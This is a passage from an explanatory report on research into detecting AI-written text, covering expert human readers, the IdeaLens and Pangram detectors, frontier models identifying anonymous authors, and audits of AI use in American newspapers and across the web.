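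Individual readers were much less consistent. One caught only 59% of the AI articles overall and none in the final batch, because that reader took contractions, slang and other informal touches as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles. Voting worked well because the readers looked for different things and so seldom made the same mistake.

Readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, and words such as "testament" and "crucial" were common signs of AI writing. They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including lists of exactly three items. Grammar and punctuation came up in 25% of explanations, originality in 24%, and quotations in 22%, often because every expert in an article sounded the same. One reader noticed recurring names, and the researchers confirmed that an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

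Four people who didn't use AI for writing also judged the first batch. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and mistook about half of the human-written articles for AI, yet they were nearly as confident as the experienced readers.

The five-person panel shows that some people can detect AI-written text without training, but not how many. Russell and colleagues first tried five people with varied backgrounds, found that the one who edited AI text every day was almost perfect, and then recruited four more like that person. All four did well, but four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of only about half. The design also can't separate practice from talent, since people who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to take up editing. The panel mistook none of the 150 human articles for AI writing, but that result is still compatible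 with a false positive rate of about 2%. The articles were all American nonfiction of under 1,000 words, and the AI versions came from 2024 models.

### Separating ideas from wording

The group's Frankentexts are hard for detectors to classify because a model stitches these stories together mostly from passages people wrote. The reverse problem arises when a person plans a text and a model writes it. In August 2026, Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-written. Druckenmiller readily agreed that he had used AI, and Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's editorial pages, defended the argument as Druckenmiller's own. A detector that analyses wording can't determine whether the ideas were his.

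Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to detect whether the ideas in a text came from a human or an AI. They had no large collection of texts labelled by who thought of the ideas, so they took about a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI and assumed that each document's ideas and wording came from the same source. A language model reduced each document to an outline whose items each had a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of the content. A second pass paraphrased the outlines to remove the original wording. They then trained IdeaLens to predict Pangram's label from the outline alone.

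As a control, they trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents with the same labels, so any difference between the two must come from the outlines. To compare them, 17 computer science students and faculty wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-written stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories, Pangram 4 flagged 8%, and ProseLens flagged none.

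The researchers also had AI models write from human plans. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the results when the prompt gave only a topic, but only 6.8% when it contained a full outline of a human document. Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4% of the texts written from full outlines, which was correct by its own standard because AI had written the words. When the plans came from AI documents, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% of the results at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drop.

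The 68% comes from only 50 stories, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 79%. Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because the stories that IdeaLens classified as human generally included events or details that the writers had added. The training labels are a more basic weakness. If someone gave a chatbot a detailed plan and published the result, Pangram would label the text as AI, and IdeaLens would learn to classify that person's ideas as AI-generated. IdeaLens also detects 77.6% of the reworded essays, fewer than Pangram does.

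### General models as detectors

Russell and colleagues also asked two general models, GPT-4o and o1, to judge their 300 articles. Even with a guidebook drawn from the readers' explanations, the best version caught 78% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones. Less than two years later, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that general models match trained detectors. The researchers, who include Iyyer and a Pangram employee, gave each model a text and a simple prompt, with no web access or examples.

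On about 36,000 documents from 24 datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents, and Pangram flagged none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol identified the source of a text's ideas with 90% accuracy, compared with 87% for IdeaLens. Most of the datasets were public, so they might have been in the models' training data, but accuracy was only slightly lower on 200 newer stories.

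A detector can catch 97% of AI texts with almost no false positives only if the total variation distance between AI and human writing is about 0.97 or more. So, at least on these datasets, AI writing has not become nearly indistinguishable from human writing, contrary to what Sadasivan and colleagues expected in their impossibility argument. Recent text may be harder to classify. On news articles newer than all the models, the general models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram considered human as AI-written, though nobody could verify who had written them.

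Desai and colleagues then asked the models to name the person who wrote a text. They used 15,136 anonymous reviews, never made public, of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped run the conference, did these experiments himself so that the others never saw the reviews. The reviews came from 3,342 people, and the models had no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, or 50% if the name had to match exactly.

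The identification rate depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen. The researchers gave Fable 5.2 only the reviewers' names and asked how familiar each one was. It later identified 76% of the reviews by people it had rated most familiar and none by those it had rated unknown. Conference reviewers publish a lot, so the 55% doesn't apply to the general public. In a test on recent short stories, Fable 5.2 named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-rating site, but only 4% of the stories by writers without a profile there.

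People the models do know can't easily become anonymous again. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from a model that has trained on them, and the models rarely refused to name an author. Rewording text with AI helped only partly. On a separate set of private reviews from six researchers, it cut two other models' accuracy from about 41% to about 15%.

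## Audits of published writing and use of the methods by others

A detector that makes few mistakes on texts of known origin can also help estimate how much published writing comes from AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram flagged 17,059 of them, or 9.1%, as partly or fully AI-written.

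### The newspaper audit

The researchers started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles. About twice a week, they downloaded up to 50 new articles from each site. A quarter of the listed sites qualified, and local and regional papers dominated the sample, so the 9.1% figure does not estimate how much AI writing the average American reads.

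Pangram divides an article into segments, scores each one and then labels the whole. Russell and colleagues reduced its labels to three: human-written, mixed and AI-generated. Of the flagged articles, 57% were AI-generated and 43% were mixed. The researchers counted an article as mixed if Pangram found both human and AI writing in it, or labelled it only "possibly AI" or "likely AI". Even when Pangram found both kinds of writing, nobody can tell from the label whether a reporter had AI draft some paragraphs or just polish them.

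The share of flagged articles varied a great deal:

| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| News in three national papers | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three papers | 4.6% |

The circulation figures date mostly from 2019 and cover only 55% of the articles. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles from newspapers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% from those owned by Hearst. At Advance Publications, it flagged 81% of weather reports, which are formulaic and for which the company discloses some of its AI use.

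The 31% rate in other languages, mostly Spanish, might have been a side effect of machine translation. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran Pangram again. Translation usually lowered the scores, so it probably doesn't explain the high rate, though they tried only one translation system.

Russell and colleagues gathered 44,803 opinion pieces that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025. In summer 2025, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles from the same papers to be flagged for AI use. Most of the 219 authors with a flagged piece were occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate among veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Many of the occasional contributors may have written a draft and had AI revise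 it, since nearly nine in ten flagged opinion pieces were mixed.

The researchers checked 200 flagged articles from 200 newspapers and found that only seven authors had disclosed using AI. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. Some of the nondisclosure may be reasonable, since few people would expect a reporter to disclose using AI to check grammar.

They also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. The ratio is 8.2, but because the human group had only five cases, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to 20. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a small newspaper that publishes AI text may have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

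### How many flags could be wrong

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the strictest limit that Jabarian and Imas proposed for detectors, Pangram would wrongly flag about 930 articles even if people had written the entire sample. That is 5.5% of the 17,059 articles it flagged. The rate would have to be 9.1% for false positives to account for all of them.

The same error rate would distort the figure for national news far more. Pangram flagged only about 72 of some 10,000 news articles, and a 0.5% false positive rate could account for 51 of them. Subtracting half a percentage point from both rates would leave 4.1% for opinion and 0.2% for news, a much larger ratio than 6.4. False positives would exaggerate the contrast only if Pangram mistook human opinion writing for AI more often than it mistook human news.

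The audit also checked how often Pangram mistakes human writing for AI writing. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. This false positive rate of 0.1%, with a plausible range of 0.04% to 0.23%, is far below the 4.6% it flagged in summer 2025. The test may have been somewhat easy, because companies that train detectors may well use old newspaper articles as examples of human writing.

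Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 500 it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the first group and 392 of the second. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would clear about 2,100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and flag about 3,400 that Pangram labelled human-written, though the two detectors would flag fairly similar numbers overall. The comparison left out mixed articles, which are probably the hardest to classify.

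### Pangram's role and independent tests

Pangram's Bradley Emi and its chief executive, Max Spero, co-wrote the audit and also wrote the company's technical report. Katherine Thai, another co-author, now works there too. The paper discloses the connection by listing Pangram Labs among its affiliations, but the company has a commercial interest in a study that relies on its detector. The audit's figure for the detector's false positive rate on news, 0.001%, comes from a post by Emi on Pangram's blog.

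Tests by people without such ties therefore deserve more weight. Jabarian and Imas, who declared no conflicts of interest in their working paper for BFI, tested detectors on 1,992 passages from six genres, including news, reviews and résumés, and on versions written by four AI models. Pangram made almost no errors in either direction on medium and long passages. It also remained accurate when they disguised AI text with StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI were vulnerable to it. According to the audit, Pangram's false positive rate in their study was 0.08%, or fewer than two mistakes in a collection this size.

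*Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 study of the sources that AI search engines cite, includes a test of Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, a large benchmark for detectors, and 200 texts from recent AI models. It reports no errors by either program. However, zero errors in 200 human texts is compatible with a false positive rate of 1.5%, which would produce about 2,800 false flags in the newspaper collection. The 5,029 older opinion pieces are much better evidence about newspapers, even though they come from the audit itself.

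In a June 2026 study described by NPR, Pangram was the most consistently accurate of four detectors tested on 160 academic papers. It detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI writing, and in 37 of 40 that a person had rewritten from AI text. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram's high scores on AI-revised academic text largely disappeared after the researchers ran the text through a humanizer. The newspaper audit could therefore have missed articles whose writers tried to hide their use of AI, so its 9.1% figure may be too low.

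The writers in NPR's report complain of the opposite error, in which detectors label human writing as AI-generated. Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector labeled a passage as AI-generated with 98.7% confidence. Computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch offered a possible reason. Many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and text from a model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model. NPR doesn't name the detector in Shane's case or those that flagged the ghostwriter Sally McGraw, so neither complaint is evidence about Pangram's error rate.

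An error rate that is harmless in an audit can be serious for an individual. If 0.1% of human articles are wrongly flagged, an estimate of 9.1% barely changes, but each wrongly flagged writer could be accused of using AI. The Authors Guild warned in May 2026 that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts". McGraw told NPR that she now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas to seem more human. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the results, but he wants editors to reject suspicious submissions without accusing the writers.

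Russell and colleagues similarly caution that their results are a detector's outputs, not findings about any journalist's conduct. But they link to individual flagged articles as examples, which makes the caution harder for readers to follow.

### Measuring AI text across the web

The group's work has also reached outside researchers through EditLens, a model that estimates how much AI has contributed to a text. It scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). Thai, Emi, Elyas Masrour and Iyyer described the model in a 2025 paper, and Pangram released a version that anyone can download, often called Open Pangram.

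*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), published by Pew Research Center in August 2026, reported that one in ten webpages in July 2026 showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Pew ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 monthly snapshots of the web, beginning in January 2021. Among pages in the July 2026 snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random sample, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general.

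Pew's researchers checked 62,370 pages with Pangram's commercial model, which agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.61, because most pages were human-written and the models would have agreed on about 90% by chance. These figures imply that when one model flagged a page, the other did too only about 60% of the time. The overall trends were similar, which is what Pew needed. Open Pangram also flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, many more than the commercial model did, and Pew treats these as probable errors.

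A larger study put the share of AI text much higher. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the English ones, then corrected for both detectors' errors. In outline, if a detector flags a share *q* of pages, has a false positive rate *f* and a detection rate *d*, the true share *p* is:

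*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If a detector flags 20% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 80% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.20 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model that lets the error rates vary by language, type of site and text length, and accounts for uncertainty in those rates in the final estimate. They estimated the false positive rate mainly from pages that predate 2022, and the rate of missed AI text from collections of known origin.

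Two differences in method could explain why Visokay and colleagues' figure is more than twice Pew's. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens and menus, which people have little reason to write with AI. They also corrected for AI text that the detectors missed, whereas Pew reported the share that its detector flagged. Pew looked only at English pages, which should have narrowed the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

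Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on prominent sites, as Russell and colleagues had with newspapers. They ranked sites by PageRank, which is higher for sites with links from many well-linked sites. In the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected group. The difference remained after they adjusted for language, length and type of web address.

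In both projects, outside researchers based their main results on a model that Iyyer helped develop, but the projects don't provide two independent confirmations of its accuracy. Visokay and colleagues declined to count Pangram's commercial model as separate evidence because its errors were too closely tied to Open Pangram's, and the same objection applies to Pew's cross-check. Visokay's team used Binoculars as a more independent comparison, but only for English, because it caught only 15% of AI text in a multilingual test.

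The newsletter platform Substack has also adopted the open model to detect machine-written newsletters, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Factuality tests at AI companies

FActScore, which checks a biography one claim at a time, has influenced at least two large AI developers. In 2024, Google DeepMind adapted the method to other subjects in SAFE. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published with the model in August 2025, charts GPT-5's hallucination rates on FActScore and two other tests, LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* gives the hallucination rates on FActScore as 1.0% for GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode and 5.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

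"FActScore" can mean a set of people for a model to write about or a procedure for checking what it writes, and a developer can use the set without the procedure. Weights & Biases calls FActScore a dataset. GPT-5 could also browse the web during the test, whereas ChatGPT had to rely on what it had learned in training when Min and colleagues measured its factual precision at 58.3% in 2023. GPT-5's 1.0% error rate is therefore not directly comparable with that figure.

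In the later *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI measured hallucination with SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers, instead of FActScore. Short answers are much easier to grade than a biography with dozens of claims, but they show less about how accurate a model stays over several paragraphs.

### Human evaluation after LongEval

LongEval's guidelines were for researchers who ask people to judge long text, and a survey of later papers gives some idea of whether practice improved. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers that used human evaluation of long-form generation, all from the main language-processing conferences of 2024 and 2025. Five annotators read the papers and recorded which of 20 details each one reported, such as the number of judges, their pay and the instructions they received. The median paper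 reported seven, even though the annotators gave credit for any information about a detail.

The two surveys are easiest to compare on how often papers reported agreement between judges. LongEval found that 12 of the 44 papers with human evaluation of long summaries did so (27%), and Mei and colleagues later found it in 46% of papers. The higher figure may reflect an improvement, but LongEval covered only summaries, while the later survey also covered dialogue, stories and other kinds of text, where reporting habits may always have been different.

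Other practices remained poor. Only about half of the papers included the instructions given to judges, 29% mentioned payment, and 65% didn't state where the judges were recruited. Karpinska and colleagues had shown in 2021 that English teachers and crowd workers can reach different conclusions about the same stories, so readers who don't know who the judges were have little basis for trusting their ratings. None of the papers used a statistical calculation to decide how many texts to evaluate.

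Human evaluation has also become less common in relative terms. Mei and colleagues used a keyword search to narrow 9,172 conference papers to 8,408, then had three language models sort those by topic and method. Adding up their counts for each year gives the following totals:

| Year | Papers on long-form generation | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
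| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The counts are approximate because about a fifth of the papers the researchers later read in full did not qualify. The number of papers with human evaluation still rose in 2025, but the number on long-form generation rose much faster. Half of the 284 papers used a language model as a judge, and a fifth of those relied on it alone for some of the qualities they measured.

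None of this can be traced to LongEval. Mei and colleagues don't cite it, and their results don't show how many researchers adopted its central recommendation, to judge a summary clause by clause. Yes-or-no judgements were the most common format, used in 26% of papers, but they can apply to a whole text as well as to a clause.

### Citations, press coverage and jobs

Citing a study is weaker evidence of its influence than using its method. Jabarian and Imas, for example, cite the group's study of experienced readers, which helped them frame their question, but they don't use its method. They acknowledge that some people can recognise AI writing, then argue that human checking can't keep up with the volume and turn to software.

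The press has paid most attention to the work on detection. On her website, Russell lists a *Forbes* article about the experienced readers in April 2025, and a profile of the newspaper audit in *The Atlantic* and a mention in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026. The audit examined the opinion pages of three papers, including the *Journal*. The coverage brings the findings to a wider audience, but it isn't evidence that any newsroom changed its rules.

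Former members' jobs are also indirect evidence of the group's influence. Krishna works at Google DeepMind and Song at Google, and both could apply what they learned in the group, but an employer may hire researchers for their general ability and never use the methods in their papers. Thai's job at Pangram is stronger evidence because the company released the model she developed with Iyyer, and Pew and Substack have since used it.
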